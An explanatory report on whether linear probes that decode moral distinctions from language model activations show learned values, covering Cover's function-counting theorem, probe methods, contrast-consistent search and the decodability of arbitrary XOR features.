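# Linear decodability as a baseline for judging moral probe results in language models

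## What is a linear probe, and what is a moral direction?

A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers before it produces any output. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on those numbers to predict a property of the text. If the probe succeeds, a weighted sum of the numbers carries information about that property. Researchers have probed language models for grammar, sentiment and truth, and more recently for morality, such as whether a sentence describes a betrayal or a greeting, or a harmful or harmless act. The moral probes work very well, and some people conclude that language models have learned human values, or that human values must be simple. How far the results support either conclusion depends on how well linear probes predict other properties.

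Linear probes came out of research on image recognition. Alain and Bengio introduced them in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), where they trained linear classifiers on a network's intermediate layers and found that the classes were easier to separate linearly in deeper layers.

### From a sentence to a vector

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In an example from Keller and Eisenmann's *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces these with the identifiers 359, 71 and 66291. The model then looks up a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, for each identifier. At this stage, a token has the same vector wherever it occurs.

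The layers of the model change that. Each layer contains an attention module, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block, which transforms each token's vector separately. Both add their output to what is already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update, in slightly simplified form, as

h(layer ℓ) = h(layer ℓ−1) + attention output + feed-forward output.

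The vector at any layer is the original token vector plus everything the layers so far have added. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of the word "bat". Its vector might at first carry features of both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose the animal features once attention has added information from the word "baseball" earlier in the text.

The vector at a given layer is called the activation, and its number of entries is the hidden dimension, d. OLMo-2 1B, a small open model from the research institute Ai2, has 16 layers and a hidden dimension of 2,048, so a five-token sentence gives five vectors of 2,048 numbers at each layer. A probe for whole sentences needs one vector per sentence, so researchers usually take either the last token's vector or the average of all the tokens' vectors.

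### Training a probe

In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) probed OLMo models with 240 pairs of sentences, such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". One sentence in each pair has moral content, and the other is a neutral sentence of similar length and structure. The pairs cover six categories from moral foundations theory in psychology: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty.

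The procedure is short. The researcher runs every sentence through the model, averages over tokens, and stores the resulting activation h together with its label, +1 for moral and −1 for neutral. The model's own weights stay frozen. The researcher then fits a weight vector w, with one entry for each entry of h, and a single number b, so that

sign(w·h + b)

matches the label as often as possible. Here w·h means: multiply each entry of w by the corresponding entry of h and add up the products. The points where w·h + b equals zero form a hyperplane, which is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. Activations on one side of it get the moral label and activations on the other side get the neutral one. Finally the researcher applies the fitted probe to sentences that played no part in the fitting.

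In the follow-up paper *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained a separate probe for each foundation on 32 pairs of sentences, so each probe had 2,049 adjustable parameters but only 64 training sentences. On OLMo-2 1B, all six probes reached 100 percent accuracy on held-out sentences at their best layers. This figure is less reliable than it looks because each test set had at most 16 sentences and the accuracy is from the best of 16 layers. Even for a score of 16 out of 16, the 95 percent confidence interval extends down to about 79 percent.

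A probe's score also depends on how the pairs are designed. "She betrayed the woman" differs from its partner in one word, and a probe can score well by detecting that the word is loaded. Reblitz-Richardson made this point about the standard pairs and built a harder set in response.

### Two ways to get a direction

A direction is a vector of length one, an arrow in activation space along which researchers measure a concept. There are two common ways to compute one. The researcher can take the trained probe's weight vector w and scale it to length one. Or the researcher can skip the training, average the activations of each class, and subtract:

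direction = (mean of moral activations) − (mean of neutral activations), scaled to length one.

The two methods can give different results, and the invented two-dimensional activations below show why. The second pair of sentences is about a banker, and this change of topic moves the activations of both sentences by one unit on each coordinate.

| Sentence | Label | Activation h | Probe: w·h + b | Mean difference: score − 2.5 |
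|---|---|---|---|---|
| She betrayed the woman | moral | (3, 1) | +1 | +0.5 |
| He robbed the banker | moral | (4, 2) | +1 | +1.5 |
| She greeted the woman | neutral | (1, 1) | −1 | −1.5 |
| He phoned the banker | neutral | (2, 2) | −1 | −0.5 |

The moral mean is (3.5, 1.5) and the neutral mean is (1.5, 1.5). Their difference is (2, 0), which gives the direction (1, 0) when scaled to length 1. A sentence's score along this direction is its first coordinate. A threshold of 2.5, halfway between the two means' scores, sorts all four sentences correctly.

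Logistic regression, the usual way to train a probe, gives a different result. When a hyperplane can separate the classes, logistic regression converges to the one that leaves the widest gap between them. Here that gives w = (1, −1) and b = −1. For the first sentence the sum is 3 − 1 − 1 = +1. Scaled to length one, the direction is (0.71, −0.71). In this example the second coordinate tracks the topic and carries no information about morality. Subtracting it cancels the shift that the topic causes in the first coordinate.

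In this example, the trained probe is better for classifying sentences, and the mean difference is better for changing an activation from neutral to moral. Suppose a fifth sentence, "The broker emailed the bank", is neutral but lies further along the topic shift, at (4, 4). The trained probe gives 4 − 4 − 1 = −1, which correctly labels it neutral. The mean difference gives 4 − 2.5 = +1.5, which wrongly labels it moral. To change "She greeted the woman" from neutral to moral, we can add the raw mean difference (2, 0), which moves its activation from (1, 1) to (3, 1), the same activation as "She betrayed the woman". Adding w instead moves it to (2, 0), which the probe also labels moral, though no sentence in the data has an activation like that.

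*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) described this weakness of logistic regression while looking for a direction that separates true statements from false ones. The mean-difference direction classified about as well as the logistic regression direction and had more effect on the model's output. This pattern did not always hold in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026), which compared both methods on one eight-billion-parameter model. For deception and for awareness of high stakes, logistic regression was better for detection and the mean difference was better for steering (adding a direction to the activations to see whether the output changes). For sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim), the reverse was true. The moral direction found in a model therefore depends partly on the method used to find it.

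Talk of directions also assumes that models represent high-level concepts as directions in activation space, which is called the linear representation hypothesis. Barez and colleagues consider it a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Successful probes and steering experiments support the weak version, that some concepts have a direction, but there are well-studied counterexamples to the strong version, that all concepts do.

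### Angles between directions

To compare two directions researchers use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (length of u × length of v).

The cosine of two directions is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 when they are opposite. The two directions in the toy example have a cosine of 1 × 0.71 + 0 × (−0.71) = 0.71, which corresponds to an angle of 45 degrees.

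A cosine of 0.71 is unremarkable in a plane, where two random lines meet at 45 degrees or less half the time, but in high dimensions it would be very unlikely by chance. Take two vectors with d random entries each, positive or negative with equal chance. Their dot product u·v is a sum of d terms that largely cancel, so its typical size grows only like √d, while the product of their lengths grows like d. The cosine therefore shrinks like 1/√d. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) gives the exact baseline for random directions, a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√d. That standard deviation is about 0.036 at 768 dimensions and about 0.022 at the 2,048 dimensions of OLMo-2 1B.

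The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) describes the same fact geometrically. Whichever direction is chosen as the north pole of a high-dimensional ball, nearly all of the ball's volume lies in a thin slab around the equator, at almost a right angle to the pole. By the book's bound, less than 0.04 percent of a 2,048-dimensional ball's volume lies more than a tenth of the radius from the equator.

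Reblitz-Richardson computed moral directions for OLMo-2 1B by both methods and found that, for each foundation, the probe weights and the mean difference had an average cosine between 0.67 and 0.72. Although these cosines are moderate, they are about thirty standard deviations above chance. They are weaker evidence of a single true direction, because both methods used the same sentences and should agree to a fair extent anyway. But they do rule out that the probe weights are mostly noise, which is a real worry with 64 sentences and 2,049 parameters.

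A space of 2,048 dimensions can hold at most 2,048 directions at exact right angles to one another, but vastly more at almost right angles. Many interpretability researchers suspect that models use this extra room to store more features than they have dimensions, an idea known as the superposition hypothesis. If so, a model has room for directions that represent even minor concepts, and finding a direction for a concept is only weak evidence that the concept is important.

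### The inference and the objection

A moral probing study typically reports a direction and a high probe accuracy. This report examines whether such a result shows that the model has learned human values, or that values are simple because one direction is enough to capture them. A commenter on the LessWrong post *value learning needs a low dimensional bottleneck* argued that values are simple, citing emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow bad task, such as writing bad code, begins to behave badly in general. One or a few directions often control the change, and the commenter took this to imply that "an extremely small subspace is behind a model's understanding of morality". Another commenter replied that models presumably also have only one or a few directions for "elephant".

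A more general objection is that a linear probe can read almost any distinction from a language model's activations, so its success with a moral distinction does not show that the model has learned anything specific to values. A model that had learned a lot about text, and only as much about morality as that involves, would presumably produce the same result.

How strong the objection is depends on what a study claims to have shown. "The model has a moral direction" can mean any of three things:

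- **Training separability.** Some hyperplane puts all the training sentences on the correct side. This is a fact about a finite set of points and their labels.
- **Held-out decodability.** A probe predicts the labels of sentences it was not trained on better than chance. This requires a regularity that extends beyond the training set, though the regularity may be one of vocabulary or style.
- **Use by the model.** The model's later computation depends on the direction, so that changing an activation along it changes the output in the expected way.

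Separability does not guarantee decodability, as results from an untrained model show. Reblitz-Richardson also ran the six foundation probes on OLMo-2 1B at the very start of training, when its weights were still random. A hyperplane can almost certainly separate 64 training sentences in 2,048 dimensions there too, yet average accuracy on held-out sentences was 51 percent, about chance. Accuracy rose to 73 percent after 1,000 training steps and 97 percent after 5,000, so whatever the probes detect in the trained model came from training.

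A probe can also decode information that the model does not use. Barez and colleagues point out that an activation can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. A probe finds this information as readily as any other, so a researcher has to intervene on the activations and observe the output to show that the model uses what the probe found.

The objection has a geometric and an empirical version. The geometric version is that when there are few points and many dimensions, a hyperplane can separate the points under any labeling, meaningful or not. In the toy example, no straight line in the plane puts "She betrayed the woman" and "He phoned the banker" on one side and the other two sentences on the other. But if a third coordinate lifts any one of the four points out of the plane, a flat surface can make that meaningless division and every other division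 of the four. A counting theorem makes the general case exact.

A good held-out score rules out the geometric version of the objection, because a probe trained on random labels would do no better than chance on new sentences. It does not rule out the empirical version, which is that most distinctions people find meaningful also generalize to new text. Reblitz-Richardson trained probes for six non-moral concepts (sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, number and topic) on the same model, with the same number of pairs and the same kind of matched neutral sentences. All six reached 100 percent at their best layer, as the moral foundations had. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't distinguish care and loyalty from tense, and is not enough to show that a model has acquired values.

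## How many arbitrary labelings can a hyperplane separate?

The information theorist Thomas Cover answered this question in 1965 with a formula that depends on only two quantities, the number of points N and the number of dimensions d. If the points are in general position, a hyperplane through the origin can separate

C(N, d) = 2 × [(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d−1)]

of their 2^N possible labelings. Here (n choose k) is the number of ways to pick k things out of n, and it is zero when k is larger than n. General position means that any d or fewer of the points are linearly independent. Provided that holds, the locations of the points make no difference to the count.

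A probe also has an offset b, so its hyperplane need not pass through the origin. The standard way to handle this, which Häberle and Bölcskei (2026) describe in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, is to add an entry equal to 1 to every vector. The offset becomes the weight on that entry, and d goes up by one. For the four invented sentences of the previous section, N is 4 and d is 2 + 1 = 3, which gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 separable labelings out of 16. The other two labelings are the division that no straight line could make and the same division with its labels swapped. Another coordinate adds (3 choose 3) = 1 inside the bracket and brings the count to 16.

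### Adding one point at a time

*Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (Rotondo, Cosentino Lagomarsino and Gherardi, 2019) gives a short version of Cover's proof. Suppose we know how many labelings of N points a hyperplane can separate, and we add one more point. Many hyperplanes usually produce each separable labeling of the original points, since a hyperplane can move a little without crossing a point.

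If one of these hyperplanes passes through the new point, tilting it slightly can put the point on either side, so the old labeling extends in two ways. Otherwise, the new point is on the same side of all of them, and the labeling extends in only one way. The new count is therefore the old count plus the number of old labelings that some hyperplane through the new point can produce.

A hyperplane that contains both the origin and the new point contains the whole line between them. Positions along that line then have no effect on which side a point falls, so we can project the line away. This leaves N points in d − 1 dimensions, and the extra term is C(N, d−1):

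C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d−1).

A single point can take either label, so C(1, d) = 2, and the count is 0 in zero dimensions. Under the recursion, each remaining entry below is the sum of the entry above it and that entry's left neighbor.

| Points N | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 3 | d = 4 | All labelings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
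| 4 | 2 | 8 | 14 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 22 | 30 | 32 |

We can derive Cover's formula by tracing an entry back to the top row. This takes N − 1 steps, each going either straight up or up and one column to the left, so (N−1 choose k) paths have k leftward steps. A path stays inside the table if k is at most d − 1, and each such path contributes the 2 at its end in the top row. Adding these contributions gives the formula.

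Each path is a string of N − 1 two-way choices, just like a string of coin flips. Dividing the formula by 2^N therefore gives

separable fraction = probability of at most d − 1 heads in N − 1 fair coin flips.

### The numbers for 2,048 dimensions

OLMo-2 1B, the small model from the previous section, has d = 2,048, so the separable fraction is the chance of at most 2,047 heads. With 64 training sentences there are only 63 flips, so the fraction is exactly 1, and some hyperplane separates each of the 2^64 labelings (about 18 billion billion). The same is true for any number of sentences up to 2,048. Linear algebra gives the same result, because requiring w·h to equal a chosen +1 or −1 for each of 64 linearly independent activations sets 64 equations in 2,048 unknowns, which always have a solution.

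At N = 4,096 there are 4,095 flips, so "at most 2,047 heads" means fewer heads than tails. Because the number of flips is odd, a tie is impossible, and the probability is exactly one half.

For other values of N, a bell curve is accurate enough. N − 1 flips give (N − 1)/2 heads on average, with a standard deviation of √(N − 1)/2. The cutoff is 2,047.5, halfway between 2,047, the highest count that qualifies, and 2,048.

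| Points N | Average heads | Standard deviation | Position of the cutoff | Separable fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 31.5 | 4.0 | out of reach | exactly 1 |
| 4,000 | 1,999.5 | 31.6 | 1.52 deviations above average | 0.935 |
| 4,096 | 2,047.5 | 32.0 | at the average | exactly 1/2 |
| 4,500 | 2,249.5 | 33.5 | 6.02 deviations below average | about 0.9 in a billion |

The tutorial *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* gives nearly the same approximation in one expression, which amounts to placing the cutoff (2d − N)/√N standard deviations from the mean. The fraction of labelings that a hyperplane can separate falls from nearly all to nearly none over a range of a few multiples of √N, which is narrow compared with N.

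Researchers call the halfway point, N = 2d, the capacity of the perceptron (an early name for a linear classifier). Chung (2017), in *Statistical Mechanics of Neural Processing of Object Manifolds*, distinguishes it from the VC dimension, the largest number of points for which every labeling is separable. Here the VC dimension is 2,048 and the capacity is 4,096 for a probe without an offset. Adding an offset raises them to 2,049 and 4,098.

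### What a perfect training fit is worth

The share of labelings that a hyperplane can separate depends on the ratio of points to dimensions. *Understanding the Nature of Generative AI as Threshold Logic in High-Dimensional Space* (2026) states that "almost any configuration of points becomes linearly separable" when the dimension is high enough, which is correct for a fixed number of points. The same paper notes that the share of Boolean functions (yes-or-no functions of n binary inputs) that a hyperplane can compute shrinks as n grows. This happens because n inputs have 2^n combinations, so the number of points grows much faster than the number of dimensions. A hyperplane can compute 14 of the 16 functions of two inputs, 104 of 256 for three, and 1,882 of 65,536 for four. For three inputs, Cover's formula gives 128 rather than 104 because it assumes that the points are in general position,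 whereas some planes contain four corners of a cube.

Moral probe studies often have far fewer sentences than dimensions. With 64 sentences in 2,048 dimensions, a perfect training fit is equally possible whether the labels track morality or come from coin flips, so it is not evidence that they track morality. Pooling all 480 sentences from the 240 pairs that Reblitz-Richardson used would not change this.

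Training accuracy becomes informative with much more data. For 10,000 unrelated sentences on the same model, a hyperplane can separate fewer than one in 10^800 of the possible labelings, so a perfect fit would show that the labels follow some pattern in the activations, even without a test set.

### Why coin-flip labels fail on new sentences

Cover also asked when a separated training set determines the label of a new point. Häberle and Bölcskei call a new point ambiguous if the training set stays separable after the point is added with either label. This is the two-way case in the proof above, so the share of separable labelings that leave the point ambiguous is C(N, d−1)/C(N, d). This share is 1 for 64 points in 2,048 dimensions. As the number of dimensions grows, the share approaches 1 for up to two points per dimension and 1/(N/d − 1) beyond that, which is one half at three points per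 dimension.

In a small study, then, the requirement to separate the training set does not constrain the labels predicted for new sentences. Those depend on which of the many separating hyperplanes the training procedure finds. It may well find one that generalizes, but only if the labeling follows some regularity.

Suppose a researcher takes 80 unrelated sentences, flips a coin to label each, trains a probe on 64 and tests it on the other 16. The test labels are independent of the sentences and the training labels, so each test prediction is correct with probability one half and the probe's expected test accuracy is 50 percent.

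A hyperplane can separate all 2^80 labelings of the 80 training sentences. For each one, a given training procedure produces one probe, which predicts one of the 65,536 possible labelings of the 16 test sentences. If the test labels are assigned at random, the chance of a perfect test score is therefore 1 in 65,536. If the researcher tries 16 layers and reports the best, the chance rises to at most 16 in 65,536, or about 1 in 4,000. High dimensionality alone is thus a poor explanation for the perfect held-out scores on the six moral foundations.

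*Random Embeddings and Linear Regression can Predict Protein Function* (2021) seems to confuse separating fitted points with predicting new ones. It says that vectors from untrained networks do surprisingly well as baselines in many tasks, and explains this by Cover's theorem. But the theorem concerns points the classifier has already fitted. When an untrained network supports good predictions on new items, a more likely reason is that its random transformation preserves much of the information in the input.

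A simple model shows how far apart fitting and generalizing can be. Suppose activations vary independently, with a standard deviation of 1, in each of 2,048 dimensions, and the means of the two classes lie a distance 2m apart. Estimate the mean-difference direction from 64 training sentences and use it to classify new ones. The held-out accuracy is approximately

Φ( m² / √(m² + d/N) ),

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations. The numerator is the push that the real class difference gives a new activation toward the correct side. The term d/N, here 2,048/64 = 32, is the noise that comes from estimating 2,048 entries from 64 examples.

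| Half the distance between class means (m) | Training accuracy | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (coin-flip labels) | about 100% | 50% |
| 2 | about 100% | 75% |
| 3 | about 100% | 92% |
| 4 | about 100% | 99% |

Training accuracy is near 100 percent even in the first row because each training activation is part of the average that defines the direction. The activation's dot product with itself, a term that a new sentence lacks, contributes about 2,048 toward the correct side. The other 63 activations contribute noise with a standard deviation of √(63 × 2,048), or about 359, so a training sentence falls on the correct side by nearly six standard deviations.

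For a given m, the held-out accuracy is the same whether moral content, vocabulary or style causes the difference between the means.

### Activations on surfaces and in clusters

Real activations are unlikely to fill all 2,048 dimensions evenly, and many researchers think that such data lie near a surface of much lower dimension. Fewer labelings may then be separable. If the activations lie in a flat subspace of r dimensions through the origin, and are otherwise in general position, r replaces d in Cover's formula. For 64 sentences and a hyperplane through the origin, half of all labelings would be separable at r = 32, but only about 0.1 percent at r = 20.

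But a surface with few dimensions can still curve through many. For example, the points (t, t², t³, …, t^d) form a one-dimensional curve as t varies, yet any d of them (leaving out t = 0) are linearly independent. Sentences along such a curve would therefore have as many separable labelings as sentences scattered through the whole space.

Häberle and Bölcskei derived a general rule for capacity, which they define as the largest N at which at least half of all labelings are separable for almost every set of N points from the data. Capacity equals twice the smallest number of dimensions spanned by any part of the data that has a nonzero chance of containing a random point. It is 2s for an s-dimensional subspace, but can be higher for a curved s-dimensional surface, so low intrinsic dimension alone does not refute the geometric objection.

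A researcher can check this without knowing the shape of the data. Another of their results bounds the number of separable labelings for any set of vectors, based on which subsets are linearly independent. If the 64 training activations have rank 64, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, every labeling is separable, even if the data are curved or clustered.

Clusters matter in a different way. Rotondo and colleagues counted the labelings that give the same label to every member of a group, as one would want for several photographs of the same object. For pairs of points with cosine similarity ρ, the capacity in pairs per dimension is approximately

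2 / (3 − 2Ψ), with Ψ = (2/π) × arctan √((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)).

When the partners coincide (ρ = 1), this gives 2 pairs per dimension, as if each pair were a single point. It gives 1.26 at ρ = 0.6 and 1 when the partners are orthogonal (ρ = 0). In 2,048 dimensions, that is 4,096, about 2,580 and 2,048 pairs, respectively.

Near-duplicates thus add little to the effective number of points. A set of 10,000 sentences built from 500 templates may behave more like 500 points if all sentences from the same template share a label. In that case, a perfect training fit is much less impressive than odds of one in 10^800 suggest.

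Repeated templates can also spoil a held-out test. If a researcher flips one coin per template and then splits the sentences at random, each template appears in the training set, and the probe can score far above 50 percent on the held-out sentences even though the labels are random. The coin-flip argument therefore needs unrelated sentences. Control tasks, which a later section covers, deliberately use such repetition to measure how much a probe can memorize.

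### Margin and regularization

Cover's formula counts a labeling as separable even if the hyperplane passes extremely close to some of the points. One might hope that a stricter standard would make a training fit meaningful again. The margin is the distance from the hyperplane to the nearest point, and the physicist Elizabeth Gardner calculated how capacity falls when the margin must be at least κ. Chung gives the result for random points whose coordinates have mean 0 and variance 1:

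capacity per dimension = 1 / ∫ (t + κ)² φ(t) dt, integrated from −κ to infinity,

where φ is the bell curve. With κ = 0 the integral is 1/2 and the capacity is 2, in agreement with Cover. With κ = 1 the capacity is 0.52, or about 1,060 points in 2,048 dimensions. Gardner's methods were not rigorous, but mathematicians later justified the results, as Maillard, Bandeira and colleagues (2024), in *Injectivity of ReLU networks*, recount.

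In a small study, however, a margin requirement does little to rule out arbitrary labelings. Sixty-four points in 2,048 dimensions is 1/32 of a point per dimension, and at that load the formula gives a margin of about 5.6. The points' standard deviation along a random direction is only 1, so even coin-flip labels can be separated by a wide gap, at least if the activations vary equally in all directions. If most of their variation is confined to a few directions, separating an arbitrary labeling may depend on small differences in the others. Its margin will then be narrow compared with the overall spread, which makes a wide margin somewhat better evidence.

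Regularization adds a penalty, usually λ times the squared length of w, to the error that the probe minimizes. Without the penalty, logistic regression on separable data can always reduce its error further by making w longer. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification* (2025) therefore uses a vanishingly small penalty and measures capacity as the largest sample on which the training error still goes to zero. A larger penalty favors wide margins, because a hyperplane close to the points needs a long w to give them confident scores. The probe may then misclassify some points when the labels are arbitrary.

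Even so, a regularized probe can fit arbitrary labels. When the classes are of equal size, the direction of w approaches the mean difference as the penalty grows, and in the model above the mean difference fitted 64 coin-flip labels almost perfectly. A good penalty can improve held-out accuracy when the labels follow a real pattern, but coin-flip labels follow none, so accuracy on unrelated sentences stays at 50 percent.

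The geometry therefore supports the objection to any claim that depends on separating a small training set, whether the concept is harm, loyalty or grammatical tense. It does not support the stronger claim that a probe will recover every distinction from new text. Only one in 65,536 of the 2^80 possible labelings of 80 sentences gives a perfect test score, but that is still 2^64 labelings. Whether these include most of the distinctions people have names for, even trivial ones, depends on what language models have learned to represent, which only experiments can show.

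## Do language models make even useless distinctions decodable?

Language models make even useless distinctions decodable in at least some cases. The evidence comes from a dispute over contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method for finding out what a language model knows (Burns and colleagues, 2023). CCS trains a linear probe to separate true statements from false ones without labels, which would be valuable for questions that people cannot answer themselves. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) argued that CCS finds whatever feature is most prominent in the activations, whether or not that feature is knowledge.

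### What contrast-consistent search finds

The researcher turns each yes-or-no question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and runs both texts through the model. To remove the obvious difference between the two, the researcher rescales the "Yes" activations and the "No" activations separately, so that each group has a mean of zero. The probe p then turns each activation into a number between 0 and 1, which is supposed to be the probability that the text is true. Training minimizes the following loss, summed over all pairs:

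[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for an answer and its opposite. The second term keeps the probe from giving both texts a probability of one half. Burns and colleagues expected that few features other than knowledge would satisfy both conditions.

For every classification of the questions, some probe makes both terms of the loss zero. If h assigns a 0 or a 1 to each question in any way, the probe with p(yes) = h and p(no) = 1 − h has a first term of (h − h)² = 0, and its second term is zero because one of the two outputs is always 0. Farquhar and colleagues also proved, for a slightly corrected version of the loss, that given any probe and any other classification, another probe has the same loss and produces that classification.

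These existence proofs do not guarantee that a linear probe can produce the required outputs, or that training would find one that does. The counting argument in the previous section implies that a linear probe can fit almost any classification of a small training set, but a probe fitted to coin-flip labels would fail on new questions.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore made the coin flip visible in the text. They gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, movie reviews followed by a statement that the sentiment was "positive" or "negative". They then added "Banana" at the end for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the other half. CCS was good at telling whether a review was positive until these words were added. Its accuracy on sentiment then fell to 50 percent, and in a substantial number of the 50 training runs the probe separated banana from shed perfectly.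 Principal component analysis and k-means clustering, two standard methods that do not use the CCS loss, also found the added words. In a more natural version, the text included the opinion of the review held by someone called Alice, and all three methods tracked her opinion.

Features vary a lot in prominence. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues added irrelevant features to solutions of math problems and measured how well several methods could still find the correct solutions. Agreement with the user's opinion made the methods much worse at this, while the tense of a sentence had hardly any effect. Yet Reblitz-Richardson found that tense is perfectly decodable in OLMo-2 1B, so a feature can be easy to decode without being prominent.

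A moral probe is less exposed to this failure because it is trained on labels, so a prominent feature misleads it only if that feature correlates with the labels. The more important question for moral probes is how a linear probe could detect the bananas at all.

### Why the exclusive-or is a hard case

When Farquhar, Varma and colleagues summarized their work online, a reader objected that the banana result seemed impossible. A probe that detects "Banana" gives the same output for both texts in a contrast pair, since both end in the same word, and its loss is therefore high. To reach a loss of zero, the probe needs these outputs:

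| Sentiment stated | Ends in "Shed" | Ends in "Banana" |
|---|---|---|
| positive | 1 | 0 |
| negative | 0 | 1 |

This is the exclusive-or (XOR) of "states positive" and "ends in Banana", which is 1 when exactly one of the two holds. The reply in the discussion was that the probe had learned the XOR. Rescaling the two groups removes the linear trace of "positive" and "negative" but not of the XOR.

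Truth has the same logical form here, because the statement is true when the stated sentiment matches the review's. But computing whether a statement fits a review has an obvious use for a model, while computing whether exactly one of "positive" and "Banana" is present has no obvious use.

If a and b are linearly decodable features with values 0 and 1, "a and b" and "a or b" are usually linearly decodable too, because the researcher only has to move the threshold on the sum a + b. No weighted sum of a and b can decode their XOR, which is true when exactly one feature is on. If the score w₁a + w₂b + c were positive in exactly those cases, the scores for (1, 0) and (0, 1) would both be positive, so their sum, w₁ + w₂ + 2c, would be positive. The scores for (0, 0) and (1, 1) would both be negative, but they have the same sum, which is a contradiction. In the first section's invented sentences,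 the division that no straight line could make is the XOR of morality and topic.

A third dimension removes the obstacle, as it did for those sentences. If the model stores the XOR itself along a new direction, every Boolean function of the two features is a weighted sum of three coordinates and a constant. For example:

- a AND b = (a + b − XOR)/2
- a OR b = (a + b + XOR)/2
- a AND NOT b = (a − b + XOR)/2

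A linear probe can decode the XOR of two features even if the new coordinate is their AND. Suppose a model has a feature a for the first name Michael, a feature b for the last name Jordan, and a third feature for the basketball player, which is on when both a and b are. The XOR equals a + b − 2 × (a AND b), so the probe can detect that exactly one of the two names is present, even though this distinction has never been useful to the model.

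### Tests on useless pairs

In January 2024, Sam Marks, a co-author of *The Geometry of Truth*, ran experiments to disprove the claim that models represent XORs of arbitrary features, but the results supported it. Marks used 1,500 statements such as "The city of Bangkok is in Thailand" and their 1,500 negations, putting "Alice:" in front of half of the statements and their negations and "Bob:" in front of the rest. Marks then took the layer 14 activation of the final period, a vector of 5,120 numbers, from Meta's LLaMA-2-13B, trained probes on 80 percent of the data and tested them on the remainder.

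Probes decoded every XOR that Marks tried with perfect or nearly perfect held-out accuracy. One was the XOR of whether a statement begins with "Alice" and whether it contains "not". Another used random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed". Memorizing cities cannot explain the Alice result, because a statement and its negation begin with the same name and so have opposite XOR labels. A probe that learned the label of one from its city would mislabel the other.

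These scores should be compared with 75 percent, because a probe for "a or b" agrees with the XOR in three of the four combinations. Marks applied this benchmark to a control in which the model's weights were shuffled. Shuffling destroys what the model has learned but preserves much of the weights' statistics. Probes could still detect the name and the word "not", but they did no better than 75 percent on the XOR. In a second control, Marks subtracted the mean from the negated and unnegated statements separately. This made "contains not" undecodable on its own, but the XOR remained decodable.

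At least one of Marks's XORs would be useful for a model to compute. The XOR of "contains not" and "is true" indicates whether the city really is in the named country, but "Alice XOR not" doesn't correspond to any similarly useful fact.

Attempts to replicate the finding on other models had mixed results. One researcher combined the Alice prefix with the sentiment of Amazon reviews. Probes decoded each feature alone with more than 90 percent accuracy, but decoded the XOR with at most 75 percent. Another report, on the very small model Pythia-70M, found XOR accuracy above 75 percent only at the last layer and at one point in training. The evidence that models make useless XORs decodable is therefore strong for short, templated statements in one 13-billion-parameter model, and weaker for longer and more varied text.

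### Useful computation or by-product?

One explanation is that computing XORs is useful in general, even if most are never needed. The information at an early layer doesn't determine which combinations of features later layers will use, but XORs make all Boolean functions of two features available to those layers. XORs with "not" seem especially useful because negation reverses the meaning of so many other phrases.

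The other explanation is that XORs are a by-product of the model using the same attention heads and neurons to process several features. The model would then compute feature a slightly differently when feature b is present. That small difference depends on both features together, and a probe in thousands of dimensions can detect it if it is systematic.

The shuffled model counts against the simplest version of this explanation, in which any large nonlinear network would make useless distinctions decodable. One researcher passed artificial features through small random networks and found no decodable XORs unless the input contained many copies of each feature. Language models store information redundantly, though perhaps not to that extent.

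*Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) gives a worked example of the by-product explanation. Newgas trained a small network to compute the AND of every pair of 100 on-off features, usually with three features on at a time. The network had 1,000 neurons for 4,950 pairs, too few to give each pair its own, and every neuron contributed to every answer. Each neuron gave each feature a weight of about +0.1 or −0.25, apparently at random, and output zero if its weighted sum was negative.

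For any two features, the neurons therefore fall into four classes. Class A has the positive weight for both features, B1 only for the first, B2 only for the second, and C for neither. Ignoring the other features, their outputs are:

| Features on | A | B1 | B2 | C | First feature | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| first only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
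| second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The four columns of outputs are linearly independent, so some weighted sum of them gives any function of the two features. For the last two columns the sums are

first feature = 4A + (8/3)B1 − 4B2 − (8/3)C,

XOR = (20/3)B1 + (20/3)B2 − (40/3)C.

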